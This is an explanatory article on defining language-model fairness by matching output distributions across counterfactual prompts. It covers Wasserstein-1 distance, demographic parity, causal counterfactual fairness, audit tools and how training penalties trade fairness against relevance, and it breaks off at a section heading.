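# Defining language-model fairness by matching output distributions across counterfactual prompts: the case for and against

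## What the criterion requires and how it is computed

A language model's output can vary with the gender, race or nationality mentioned in a prompt, even when the request is otherwise the same. Under the matching criterion, one of many proposed definitions of fairness, a model is fair if changing only the words that signal a group leaves the distribution of its outputs, scored on some property such as sentiment, almost unchanged. Supporters consider this a plain test of equal treatment. Critics argue that it is too strict, that some differences between groups are legitimate, and that swapping a word in a prompt is not the same as changing a person's group.

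A sensitive attribute is a characteristic, such as gender, race or nationality, that should not by itself lead to a person being treated worse. A counterfactual prompt is a copy of a prompt that differs from the original only in the words that indicate a sensitive attribute.

*Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gave the criterion its exact form. Most of the researchers worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and they published the paper at a computational-linguistics conference in November 2020. Their opening example uses GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They gave it the unfinished sentence "My friend is a/an [occupation], and we...", with "baker" in one version and "accountant" in the other, and had it write 1,000 continuations of each. A Google service then rated how positive or negative each continuation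 was. The baker's continuations tended to be more positive, and the distance between the two sets of scores was 0.13 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (the largest possible gap). The same procedure can compare countries, such as "Syria" and "Denmark", or first names, such as "Jake" and "Molly".

### Sampling, measures and demographic parity

The example needs 1,000 continuations because a language model can continue the same prompt in different ways. As Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Speech and Language Processing*, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the text so far. In their illustration, the next word after "So long and thanks for" is "all" with probability 0.44 and "the" with probability 0.33. In sampling, the program draws a word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. Two runs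 on one prompt can therefore produce a cheerful story and a gloomy one.

Any difference between one reply about a baker and one reply about an accountant would therefore mostly reflect chance. The criterion instead compares output distributions, meaning the probabilities of a model's possible responses to each prompt. Nobody can list all of those responses, so researchers estimate the distribution from a large sample. In their main experiments, Huang and colleagues drew 1,000 continuations per prompt, each at most 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) long.

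A measure turns each response into a number. Huang and colleagues measured sentiment with the Google service, a neural network trained on labelled sentences, and a simple word count. If a continuation contains *p* positive opinion words and *n* negative ones, the word count gives it a score of p/(p+n), so three positive words and one negative word make 0.75. A text with no opinion words gets 0.5. The word count is less accurate than the neural network (69.6% against 92.7% on the same test sentences), but they included it because trained classifiers can themselves be biased, while a list of opinion words has no learned associations with names or countries.

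The fairness idea behind the criterion comes from earlier work on systems that make yes-or-no decisions. Demographic parity requires equal rates of a favourable outcome across groups. A lender that approves 60% of its female applicants and 60% of its male applicants satisfies it, whatever else is true of the applicants. To apply this to text, one could count a continuation as favourable when its sentiment score passes some cut-off, say 0.5, and compare the shares of favourable continuations. In *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019) had already proposed a stronger condition, which they named strong demographic parity. It requires the whole distribution of scores to be the same for each group, so that the rates agree at every cut-off. Huang and colleagues adopted this version, mainly to avoid choosing a cut-off in advance.

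### The definition, step by step

1. Choose a sensitive attribute and the set A of values to compare, for instance A = {female, male}. For each value, list the words that signal it. For "male" the list might hold "he", "his", "him", "husband" and "Paul".
2. Take a prompt x that contains words from one list. Replace each of them with its counterpart from another list and leave every other word alone. The result is the counterfactual prompt x′.
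3. Let LM(x) stand for a response sampled from the model on prompt x, and let f be the measure, with values from 0 to 1. The score of the response is S(x) = f(LM(x)). Because the response is random, the score is random too.
4. Write P_S(x) for the distribution of that score, and P_S(x′) for its distribution under the counterfactual prompt.
5. Choose a tolerance ε greater than zero. The model is counterfactually fair for sentiment if, for every pair of values in A,

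W₁(P_S(x), P_S(x′)) < ε

where W₁ is the Wasserstein-1 distance.

The condition compares the sentiment scores of continuations, not their wording. A model may write about bread for the baker and tax returns for the accountant and still pass, provided the two sets of scores have similar distributions. Individual continuations don't need a match under the other prompt. Equal averages are not enough, however. Suppose four continuations about one group all score 0.5, while four about another score 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. Both averages are 0.5, but the distance between the distributions is 0.4 because the second group's scores are more spread out.

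Huang and colleagues extended a definition of fairness for classifiers. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) studied programs that flag abusive comments, and found one that rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2% likely. They called a classifier fair if its scores for every prompt and its counterfactuals differ by at most ε, or |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε. Subtraction works here because a classifier gives the same text the same score each time. A language model produces a range of scores for each prompt, so the extended definition has to use a distance between distributions instead.

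### Wasserstein-1 distance by hand

The Wasserstein-1 distance is the smallest average distance that scores must move to turn one distribution into the other. It is also called the earth mover's distance because the distributions can be pictured as two heaps of soil. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), which applies the distance to survey answers, describes the work of reshaping one heap into the other as the amount moved multiplied by how far it travels.

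For two samples of equal size, the distance is the average absolute difference between their scores when both samples are sorted and paired in order, lowest with lowest. For example, four continuations about one group might score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and four about another might score 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Each score has to move by 0.1 to reach its partner, so the distance is 0.1.

The same number comes out as an area. Draw, for each sample, the cumulative curve F(t), the share of scores at or below t. Between 0.2 and 0.3 one curve has already risen to a quarter and the other is still at zero. The same gap of a quarter opens between 0.4 and 0.5, between 0.6 and 0.7, and between 0.8 and 0.9, and elsewhere the curves coincide. Four strips, each 0.1 wide and 0.25 high, have a total area of 0.1. In symbols, for scores between 0 and 1,

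W₁ = ∫₀¹ |F(t) − F′(t)| dt

where F and F′ are the two cumulative curves. Since F(t) also fixes the share of scores above t, the integral is the average gap in favourable rates over all possible cut-offs. Jiang and colleagues proved that the two quantities are equal, and this equality is what ties the distance to demographic parity.

The distance has no sign, so the criterion treats a gap in either direction alike. It would still be 0.13 if the accountant had fared better. The distance also depends on the scale of the measure. Scores between 0 and 1 can differ by at most 1, while answers on a scale from 1 to 10 can differ by up to 9, which is why *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* divides its distances by 9.

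Two finite samples almost never match exactly, even when they come from the same distribution. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two samples of 1,000 will be about 0.014 apart on average, and two samples of 50 about 0.06. The figure of 0.13 for the baker and the accountant is far too large to be sampling noise of that size. But with a tolerance of 0.01, a model that treated both prompts identically would often fail unless the tester drew many more continuations.

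### Individual and group scores

Because one pair of prompts gives little evidence about a model, Huang and colleagues wrote ten sentence templates for each attribute, such as "[Name] is good at" or "People from [Country] are", filled each blank with every term on their list, and summarised the results in two ways.

The individual score is the average of W₁ over all templates and all pairs of values. The 29 occupations form 406 pairs in each of ten templates, so the occupation score averages 4,060 distances, computed from 290,000 continuations. This average is looser than the definition, which requires every pair's distance to stay under ε. A single distance of 0.4 among the 406 adds only about 0.001 to a template's average.

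Their group score pools each group's scores across all templates, measures the distance between that pool and the scores of the entire evaluation set, and averages the distances over the groups. *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP* (Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah, 2021) classifies fairness metrics from a survey of 146 papers. It puts the two scores in different families because the individual score compares groups with each other on the same sentence, while the group score compares each group with a common background.

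Pooling can make a real difference vanish. Suppose a model's continuations score as follows on two templates:

| Template | Women's names | Men's names | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "[Name] is good at" | all 0.6 | all 0.4 | 0.2 |
| "My coworker, [Name], is a" | all 0.4 | all 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Both templates pooled | half 0.4, half 0.6 | half 0.4, half 0.6 | 0 |

The individual score is 0.2. The group score is zero because each group's pool is identical to the other's and to the whole. Yet every prompt in the test produced a gap, and a user who writes only about coworkers would see only the gap against women.

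The differences cancel completely here because the women's and men's pools contain the same scores. If women's names scored 0.9 against 0.7 on one template and 0.1 against 0.3 on the other, the averages would still be equal, but the women's pool would be more spread out than the men's and the group score would be 0.1. That score still understates the difference between the groups. When two groups are the same size, each makes up half of the background it is measured against, so the group score is exactly half the distance between their pools. Individual and group scores from the same experiment are therefore not directly comparable.

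The distinction matters in current practice because widely available software pools scores across prompts. Bouchard (2024), in *Bring Your Own Prompts*, calls the distance counterfactual sentiment parity and presents it as part of LangFair, an open-source library from the American health company CVS Health. The library's guide, CVS Health's *Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, takes 246 prompts that mention a racial group, generates one response to each of the four versions of every prompt, and computes the distance between the groups' pooled scores. The distance between the Asian and Hispanic versions is 0.0097, yet one pair of those responses differs by 0.655. With only one response per prompt, that difference may well be an accident of sampling, and the pooled distance cannot show whether it is. The guide recommends using at least 1,000 prompts or generating more responses to each.

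Bouchard also ran the metric on five models of the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 families with five collections of prompts. The scores ranged from 0.000 to 0.137, with the highest from GPT-4o-mini on prompts that state a stereotype and ask whether the model agrees. On 78 pairs of the form "The man should work as..." and "The woman should work as...", no model scored above 0.016. These low scores are good evidence that neither gender got more positive text overall, but weaker evidence that the models responded similarly to both on each prompt.

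### How this differs from counterfactual fairness in a causal model

The word "counterfactual" has an older and more demanding use in this field. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, asked whether a decision about a person would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. To answer, they need a causal model: a set of equations stating how a person's group, observed features and hidden background factors bring one another about. The calculation infers the person's background factors from what is known, sets the group to a different value, and works out which features and which prediction would follow. In their notation a predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if

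P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every outcome y and every other value a′. Here A is the protected attribute, X the person's other observed features, and U the background factors. The arrow marks the value to which the attribute has been set.

Their car insurance example shows how much this differs from swapping a word. In it, aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive or accident-prone than anyone else. Under the causal definition, an insurer that charges more for red cars is unfair to that group, because changing a driver's race in the model also changes the likely colour of the car.

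Neither the matching criterion nor the causal test implies the other. If a language model's prompt states the driver's race and the car's colour, the word swap changes the race and leaves the car red. A model that ignores race and charges more for every red car passes the matching criterion but fails the causal test. Kusner and colleagues show that, in a linear version of the example, a regression on both race and colour is counterfactually fair because it adjusts for a group's preference for red cars. But its prediction changes when only the race in its input is swapped, so it fails the matching criterion.

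A tester applying the causal definition needs a causal model and training data, as *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) notes, while one using the word swap needs a list of words and the ability to run the language model. Proponents of the word swap acknowledged that it departs from the causal definition. Garg and colleagues wrote that they manipulate words in a text rather than individuals' identities, and Huang and colleagues described their causal graph as representing the language model rather than the process that generated the data.

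### What the definition leaves open

The formula contains three things that the tester has to supply, and each can change the result.

The procedure starts with a list of attribute values. Huang and colleagues used ten countries: Syria, Iran, Libya, Pakistan, Iraq, Denmark, Iceland, Finland, Chile and Italy. They had tried a longer list on their baseline model and kept countries for which it tended to produce the most positive or most negative text. This is a sensible way to detect bias and test a remedy, but the resulting averages are weak evidence about countries in general. Their gender lists had two values. Bouchard points out that age and disability do not reduce easily to lists of interchangeable words, and that suitable terms vary between languages and over time.

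A second choice is how to measure the outputs. Huang and colleagues found that their three sentiment classifiers worked on different scales and gave different fairness scores for the same model, although the overall trends agreed. Sentiment also covers only one aspect of a response. For open-ended answers, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, require that the probabilities of giving particular conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone be approximately equal under both prompts. They say no general formula extracts all this from free text, so they instead use the score of a reward model, which is trained on human preferences to rate responses.

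The remaining choice is the tolerance ε, and the literature offers little help in setting it. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) compares how similar two responses are in meaning. It selected its similarity metric mainly on results at a threshold of 0.9, which has no equivalent on a scale of sentiment distances. Bouchard prescribes no threshold and advises practitioners to agree on one with domain experts and affected communities. Huang and colleagues suggest that law or regulators might define fair behaviour, but they set no value of ε themselves, so their criterion does not determine whether the distance of 0.13 between the baker and the accountant is unfair.

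## The case for matching: equal treatment without a chosen cut-off

The moral argument for the matching criterion is that people who differ only in their group should get the same treatment. Defenders of the criterion add four arguments about measurement: it does not depend on a cut-off, needs no correct answers, suits models whose output is random, and can be tested by anyone who can query the model. The moral argument still needs its own support, because measuring a difference between groups well does not show that the difference is unfair.

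### Equal treatment of similar cases

The argument starts from individual fairness, the principle that a system should treat two people similarly if they are similar with respect to the task. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues set out this principle in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), and *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) links it to Aristotle's idea of justice as consistency. Dwork and colleagues wanted a condition that protects each person, because equal rates between groups can hide unfair decisions. For example, an employer can interview enough minority candidates to pass an audit while taking little care to invite the strongest ones.

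They wrote the principle as a Lipschitz condition, which limits how much a system's output may change when its input changes. Let d(x, y) be the distance between two people for a given task, from 0 for people who are alike to 1 for people who are entirely different. Let M(x) be the probabilities of the outcomes that person x faces, and let D measure the distance between two such sets of probabilities. The system is fair if, for every pair of people,

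D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Suppose a lender's chances of approving two loan applicants may differ by no more than the distance between the applicants in creditworthiness. If the applicants are 0.05 apart and the lender approves one with probability 0.70, it must approve the other with a probability between 0.65 and 0.75. If they are 0.6 apart, the probabilities may differ by as much as 0.6.

The matching criterion applies the same idea to prompts. The two people become a prompt and its counterfactual, D becomes the Wasserstein-1 distance between their sentiment scores, and d becomes the tolerance ε. Huang and colleagues made this connection, counting individuals as similar if the non-sensitive words about them are similar. If similar cases deserve similar treatment, prompts that differ only in a group term seem to be the clearest examples, because they are about as similar as two different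 prompts can be.

The weak point of this argument is the assumption that similar prompts describe similar cases. In Dwork and colleagues' framework, the metric d measures how alike two people are for a particular task, and two nearly identical descriptions can differ in the one respect that matters. They considered d one of the most challenging parts of their proposal, and thought that comparing people from different groups might require human insight and knowledge of the field. They expected that a regulator or a civil rights organisation would often supply the metric, and wanted it to be public and open to revision. The matching criterion avoids most of this work by giving every counterfactual pair the same small tolerance. This makes the criterion much easier to use, but a tester who applies it has judged the two cases in each pair to be similar for every task.

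Equal treatment can also be bad treatment. Dwork and colleagues point out that a system that gives everyone the same probabilities always satisfies the Lipschitz condition, so they used the condition as a constraint and looked for the most useful system that meets it. The matching criterion likewise needs to be combined with a measure of output quality, since a model that is equally rude about everyone satisfies it.

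### No cut-off to choose

Huang and colleagues did not want to fix a cut-off for favourable sentiment because the user may choose it, or it may be unknown when the model is trained. This worry is realistic because a language model's developer cannot foresee every product that others will build on it. *Retiring ΔDP* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of college admissions, where the cut-off changes each year with the number of places and applicants.

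A single cut-off can easily hide a difference between groups. Suppose two members of one group score 0.35 and 0.55, and two members of another score 0.45 and 0.65. At a cut-off of 0.5, half of each group passes. At 0.6, half of the second group passes and none of the first.

The Wasserstein-1 distance avoids this problem because, as Jiang and colleagues proved, it equals the average gap in favourable rates over all cut-offs. Three steps show why:

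1. Pair the sorted scores from the two prompts, as before. The distance is the average difference within these pairs.
2. Pick a cut-off τ at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. A pair with scores of 0.3 and 0.5 ends up on opposite sides of τ only if τ falls between them, which has a probability of 0.2. For any pair, this probability equals the difference between its scores. The distance is therefore also the average share of pairs that a random cut-off separates.
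3. Because the pairs are in order, all the pairs that a given cut-off separates have the higher score on the same side, either all under the original prompt or all under the counterfactual. None of them cancel out, so the share of separated pairs equals the difference between the two favourable rates.

Putting these together gives

W₁(P_S(x), P_S(x′)) = E_τ |P(S(x) > τ) − P(S(x′) > τ)|

where E_τ is the average over cut-offs spread evenly from 0 to 1. The 0.13 between the baker and the accountant therefore means that the shares of continuations counted as positive differ by 13 percentage points, averaged over all cut-offs.

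A simpler alternative is to require equal average scores. Jiang and colleagues note that researchers often do this because it makes a model easier to train. But in the earlier example of equal averages, where one set of scores was all 0.5 and the other was split between 0.1 and 0.9, the favourable rates differ at most cut-offs:

| Cut-off | Favourable, first prompt | Favourable, second prompt | Gap |
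|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 100% | 50% | 50 points |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 0% | 50% | 50 points |
| Above 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

A gap of 0.5 over a range of 0.8 gives a distance of 0.4. The averages don't reflect this distance because the first prompt does better at the lower cut-offs and worse at the higher ones, so the differences cancel.

In real data, too, two groups can have nearly equal average scores while their score distributions still differ. Han and colleagues trained a neural network to predict employment from US census survey data, with a penalty for any difference between the average scores of men and women. The penalty reduced the difference in averages by 94%, from 0.067 to 0.004, but the Wasserstein-1 distance between the two score distributions fell by only 54%, from 0.071 to 0.033.

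The argument is weaker if the criterion allows a tolerance, which is hard to avoid. *Testing Fairness with Utility Tradeoffs* (2025) relaxes strong demographic parity, which requires a distance of zero, on the grounds that absolute fairness is nearly always impossible when usefulness also counts. With a tolerance, a model can pass despite a large gap in favourable rates at a particular cut-off. For example, if all the scores are 0.49 under one prompt and 0.51 under the other, the distance is only 0.02, but at a cut-off of 0.5 the favourable rates are 0% and 100%.

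*Fair Regression* (Agarwal, Dudík and Wu, 2019) uses a stricter rule that limits the largest gap at any cut-off instead of the average gap. This rule would catch this case, but it would also treat scores of 0.49 and 0.51 as being as far apart as 0 and 1. The average gap seems more sensible for the tone of a text, which matters by degrees, but the largest gap is more informative for a score that an employer will use to accept or reject people. If the employer's cut-off is known, comparing the rates at that point is simpler still. US employment guidelines compare actual selection rates in this way, with a "four-fifths rule" that requires each group's rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's.

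Averaging over cut-offs is less arbitrary than choosing one, but it is still a choice, because it gives equal weight to every part of the classifier's scale. If texts score 0.7 under one prompt and 0.9 under the other, the distance is 0.2. Squaring every score raises the distance to 0.32, even though the ranking of the texts stays the same. Han and colleagues argue that a fairness metric should not change under this kind of rescaling. They prove this property for a distance between density curves, but don't claim it for the area between cumulative curves, which is the Wasserstein-1 distance.

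### No correct answers needed

Many fairness criteria compare a system's errors. Equalised odds, for example, requires a lender to approve people who would repay at the same rate in every group, and likewise for people who would default. Bounded group loss, which Agarwal and colleagues also study, requires the average error for every group to stay below a set level. Both require the tester to know the truth about each case.

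Much of what language models write can't be marked correct or incorrect. There is no right way to continue "My friend is a baker, and we...", for example, so there are no error rates to compare. The matching criterion instead uses the responses to one prompt as the standard for the other, which makes it one of the few options for stories, conversation and other open-ended writing.

Matching has the disadvantage of ignoring correct answers when they exist. A model that recommends the same dangerous dose to men and women passes the matching criterion, while bounded group loss would expose the error. Demographic parity even rules out a perfect classifier whenever the true outcome is correlated with group membership, as *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) notes.

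The criterion still depends on human judgement, because someone has to decide what counts as positive text. Huang and colleagues compared their automatic scores with human ratings of 100 generated sentences. The rank correlation was between 0.67 and 0.79 for the three sentiment classifiers, where 1 would be perfect agreement on the order. They also had people rate 50 continuations each of "You are a designer, and you" and "You are an accountant, and you". The distance between the two sets of ratings was 0.333 for the original model and 0.056 for a version trained to reduce sentiment bias. For "Libya is" and "Iceland is", it fell from 0.291 to 0.155. These are only two pairs of prompts, but the original gaps are much larger than the 0.06 or so that chance would typically produce with 50 evenly spread scores. Because human readers also saw a difference, it was not just an artifact of the classifiers.

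### Random outputs and single responses

Chance alone can produce a large gap between two responses. If the sentiment scores for a prompt are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two responses to it will differ by 1/3 on average. Responses to two different prompts can also happen to match when the prompts' score distributions are far apart.

*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) compares entire distributions for this reason. It represents the meaning of each response as a list of numbers, then estimates how far the responses shift when the prompt changes and tests whether the shift is statistically significant. Dwork and colleagues defined fairness over the probabilities of outcomes long before researchers applied the idea to language models.

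A tester could instead remove the randomness by making the model choose the most probable word every time, so that one response per prompt would be enough. But if users receive sampled text, this would not test the output they see.

A more serious problem is that each user receives a single response, and two distributions can be close even when one includes rare but severe responses. Suppose a model's responses about two groups all score 0.5, except that one in every hundred about the second group is abusive and scores 0. The distance between the distributions is 0.005, so the model passes even with a strict tolerance of 0.01. Comparing distributions is the right way to detect a general difference in tone, but a tester worried about occasional abuse also needs to count the worst responses.

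### A test that outsiders can run

The matching criterion requires only prompts, responses and a measure. Journalists, regulators and customers can therefore test a model that runs on a company's servers without seeing its internal workings or collecting records of real people.

The CAFFE framework is a practical example of such a test. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* introduced it in December 2025 as a tool for software testers. Under its very strict definition, a model is fair if its output does not change when two inputs differ only in a sensitive attribute. The paper calls a violation a "fairness bug" and treats it like any other software defect.

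CAFFE starts from 1,508 pairs of sentences about stereotypes, covering nine kinds of bias, including race, religion and disability. The researchers reduced each pair to a topic, a disadvantaged group and an advantaged group. To make the test easier to repeat, the tester specifies and records the purpose of the prompts (such as asking a question or requesting a recommendation), any earlier conversation, the model's version and settings, and how similar the responses have to be. A language model then writes 12 pairs of prompts for each topic and purpose, because further prompts added little new vocabulary. The model under test answers them, and CAFFE checks whether the two answers in each pair are similar enough in meaning.

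With a required similarity of 0.9, the failure rate over 10,858 pairs was 75% for GPT-4o mini, 89% for a Mistral model and 93% for a Llama 2 model. These rates depend heavily on the similarity metric. With another common metric, fewer than 10% of the pairs failed for any of the three models. The researchers chose the metric that found the most bugs, which makes sense only if most of those bugs are real. Some may not be, because the test compares single responses, which would vary by chance even if the prompts were identical.

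The required similarity matters just as much. In a further experiment with questions, 71% of GPT-4o mini's pairs failed at 0.9. The median similarity was 0.825, so fewer than half would have failed at 0.8. CAFFE therefore brings back the chosen cut-off that the Wasserstein-1 distance was meant to avoid. CAFFE accepts that different answers can both be appropriate and leaves the final verdict to the human tester, so its failure rates are best read as the share of pairs worth checking.

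The test is more practical for occasional audits than for training. The CAFFE experiments on question answering, sentiment analysis and toxicity detection used 325,728 responses from three small models, a manageable number for an occasional audit. Huang and colleagues found that generating a distribution of responses for every training prompt took too much computation, so they trained their models on a substitute that uses the model's internal representations of the text.

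### Stricter versions in current research

Some recent work requires more than similar sentiment. *Lightweight Fairness for LLM-Based Recommendations via Kernelized Projection and Gated Adapters* (Cui, Wang and Ning, 2026) studies language models that recommend films and other items. It defines fairness as giving a person "exactly the same distribution of recommendations" whatever their demographic label. The definition covers the complete list of recommended items rather than a score, and it allows no tolerance. Cui, Wang and Ning prefer it to group comparisons partly because group statistics become unstable when the data contain few members of a group. A counterfactual test avoids this problem because the tester can change the label on any user's profile.

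Testing the definition directly would take too many counterfactual prompts, so they instead train a separate classifier to guess a user's sensitive attribute from the model's internal representation of the prompt, and measure how much better than chance it does. This evidence is indirect, because a model may represent a user's gender internally without that affecting the recommendations. The classifier may also miss information that is there.

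In *COFT*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) apply matching to every token a model generates, aiming to keep next-token probabilities stable when a neutral placeholder replaces the sensitive words in the prompt. If these probabilities matched exactly at every step, every complete response would be equally likely under both prompts. The model would then meet the matching criterion on any measure of its responses, so nobody would have to choose between sentiment, toxicity and quality.

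Their method only partly matches the output distributions. It runs the model on the original and masked prompts at the same time, blends the predictions, and normally permits only tokens that are sufficiently probable under both. This reduced scores on standard bias metrics by 30% to 55% and added less than 11% to the computation, with little effect on reasoning accuracy. The result is encouraging for anyone who wants a model to disregard group terms, but a lower score on a bias test does not mean the probabilities are identical.

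### The assumption that the group term is irrelevant

All these approaches treat a change in the output as a fault, which is reasonable only if the group term is irrelevant to the task. The measurement arguments cannot establish this, because even a distance based on thousands of responses and every possible cut-off shows only how much the outputs differ.

The assumption is plausible for the sentiment of a story about Jake or Molly, but less so for some of the tasks to which researchers now apply the idea. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) defines perfect counterfactual fairness as a prediction that does not vary with the sensitive attribute, and its experiments include electronic health records, where a patient's sex can be medically relevant. One of CAFFE's examples pairs a question about how emotional sensitivity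 affects the lives of gay men with the same question about straight men, and well-informed answers to the two would probably differ.

Demir and colleagues allow for this by requiring similar "task-relevant behavior" instead of identical text, but someone still has to decide what is relevant. People disagreed about relevance long before language models existed. Dwork and colleagues quote the economist Caterina Calsamiglia, who observed that philosophers broadly agree that a person's well-being should not depend on irrelevant characteristics, and differ mainly over which characteristics are irrelevant.

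Dwork and colleagues also give an example in which ignoring a person's group causes the mistake. In one culture, the most talented students go into science and engineering and the less talented into finance, while in another the reverse is true. An organisation that wants the most talented people but judges them only by their subject will choose the wrong candidates from one of the two groups, even if it selects from both at the same rate. It needs to know each student's culture to choose well.

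## The objection that matching is too strict

A model can satisfy the matching criterion by ignoring the group term. Suppose a program deletes the occupation from every prompt before it reaches the model. "I got a new job as a sheriff" and "I got a new job as a designer" then become the same text. The distance between their sentiment distributions is zero, so the model passes at any tolerance, and it would also pass if the tester measured toxicity or quality instead. But someone who writes about starting work as a sheriff gets a continuation that could be about any job.

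Huang and colleagues pointed this out themselves. They called a model of this kind "completely fair", but wanted the generated text to depend on the term in the prompt. Such a model may still write well about everything else, so a general test of quality may not detect the problem.

The example alone shows only that a bad model can meet the criterion. To argue that the criterion is too strict, a critic has to claim that models can meet it only by giving up useful information, or that training them to meet it has this effect in practice.

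How much a model loses by ignoring a group term depends on how much of the prompt's meaning the term carries. In *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2021) argue that a fair model completing "The man performing surgery on a patient is a" should give "doctor" the same probability when "woman" replaces "man", but should still associate "surgery" with "doctor". A model that ignores gender can do both, because the prompt still mentions surgery. In "My life as a sheriff is", by contrast, the group term is the occupation, and a model that ignores it has almost nothing else to go on.

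The causal version of counterfactual fairness can be much stricter than the word swap. In *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, Fawkes and Evans (2023) study causal models whose variables take discrete values. They prove that if every variable depends on the person's group, then in almost all such models the only fair predictor gives everyone the same answer. The word swap avoids this result because it changes only the listed words, so the language model can still use the rest of the prompt.

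### Four levels of strictness

Whether a model has to ignore the group term depends on what must match. There are four main possibilities, from the strictest to the most lenient:

| What must match | Condition | Example that passes here but fails the row above |
|---|---|---|
| The text itself | With the same random numbers, the model writes the same text for both prompts | (strictest level) |
| The distribution of whole texts | Every possible text is equally likely under both prompts | A hidden coin flip decides which of two occupations gets a cheerful text and which a gloomy one |
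| The distribution of one measure | The scores have the same distribution | The model writes about bread for the baker and tax for the accountant, with the same range of moods |
| The average of one measure | The average scores are equal | One group gets only neutral text, the other an even mix of glowing and scathing text |

A model that meets one condition also meets those below it. Fawkes and Evans prove that identical outputs imply equal distributions but not the reverse, and the coin-flip example is adapted from their work. In it, each occupation gets cheerful text half the time, but the two occupations get different texts on every flip.

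The objection succeeds against the top two levels. If every text is equally likely under both prompts, the model behaves as if it had never read the group term. It could not write about baking more often for a baker than for an accountant, or use "she" more often for a woman than for a man. A 2026 attempt by Demir and colleagues to match next-word probabilities had this drawback, since it penalised even harmless differences in names and pronouns.

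The matching criterion belongs to the third level, where a model can pass without ignoring anything, so the theoretical objection is much weaker against the criterion as Huang and colleagues defined it. Liang and colleagues similarly distinguish "local" bias, a difference in the probabilities of the next word, from "global" bias, a difference in a score such as the sentiment of the whole sentence. But the methods Huang and colleagues used to train models to meet the criterion did not separate the levels as clearly.

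### Two penalties for unequal sentiment

Huang and colleagues trained two Transformer-XL language models, one with 257 million parameters (adjustable numbers) on about 28,000 Wikipedia articles, and one with 708 million parameters on about 14.6 million English news articles. Both were similar in size to GPT-2 and are tiny by current standards.

The training had three steps:

1. Train the language model in the usual way, to predict the next word.
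2. Train a small sentiment classifier that reads the language model's internal representations instead of its text. For the news model, this step used about 29 million sentences that Google's sentiment service had rated clearly positive or negative. The classifier agreed with the service on 98.7% of similar sentences held back for testing.
3. Continue training the language model on text that contains a sensitive word. Each time, replace the word with another from the list, run the model on both versions, and add a penalty if the results differ.

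In the last step, the model minimises

L = L_LM + λ · d

where L_LM is the usual error in predicting the next word, d is the difference between the two versions, and λ sets how much that difference counts. The researchers varied λ from 1 to 1,000.

The two methods differ in how they compute d. The representation penalty compares the model's internal representations just after it has read "sheriff" or "designer". Each representation is a list of numbers from the last two layers of the network. The penalty is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. Everything the model writes next depends on these numbers, so making the two lists more similar makes all of the later text more similar, including its subject matter. Huang and colleagues acknowledged that this "can be too strong" and may teach the model to ignore the sensitive word.

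The sentiment penalty passes both representations through the classifier from step 2 and compares only the outputs. If the classifier extracted only sentiment, the model could retain all its other information about sheriffs and designers. The representation penalty is thus meant to enforce the second level of strictness and the sentiment penalty the third, which makes the experiment a useful comparison of the two.

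They then tested the models on their sentence templates, none of which had appeared in training. Both penalties reduced the individual and group scores, and a larger λ usually reduced them further.

### The cost in relevance

To see what the models had lost, Huang and colleagues measured how many continuations were close in meaning to their prompts. A separate program turned each text into a list of numbers, and a continuation counted as relevant if its similarity to the prompt was above 0.4. They also counted how many continuations mentioned the sensitive word. The results for occupations in the news model were:

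| Penalty | λ | Perplexity | Relevant continuations | Continuations mentioning the occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.0 | 17.9% | 9.9% |
| Representation | 1 | 17.6 | 12.8% | 5.6% |
| Representation | 10 | 17.9 | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Representation | 100 | 18.5 | 5.9% | 1.8% |
| Sentiment | 10 | 17.7 | 14.5% | 6.4% |
| Sentiment | 100 | 17.7 | 10.8% | 4.5% |
| Sentiment | 1,000 | 17.9 | 8.4% | 2.4% |

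The strongest representation penalty reduced the share of relevant continuations by about two thirds, and the strongest sentiment penalty reduced it by about half. These shares are low partly because the similarity test is strict. For the prompt "My friend is a baker, and we", a continuation about getting together to bake cookies scored 0.301 and failed. Comparisons between models are more trustworthy than the shares themselves, since the relevance scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with human ratings of 100 sentences.

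An even stronger representation penalty, with λ at 1,000, produced a model that nearly ignored the group term. Given the prompt "I got a new job as a sheriff. Starting next week, I will be", it continued with "back for a hiring and replication at the SureStart". With the same random numbers, the designer prompt produced the same opening. Both continuations later mentioned working as an assistant and making "a good error of judgment this fall", and neither had anything to do with law enforcement or design. Only 4.9% of this model's continuations counted as relevant, and 1.1% mentioned the occupation.

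This setting was deliberately extreme, and even the original model often wrote disjointed text. But the decline in the table is gradual and begins at the weakest settings.

### Why perplexity misses the loss

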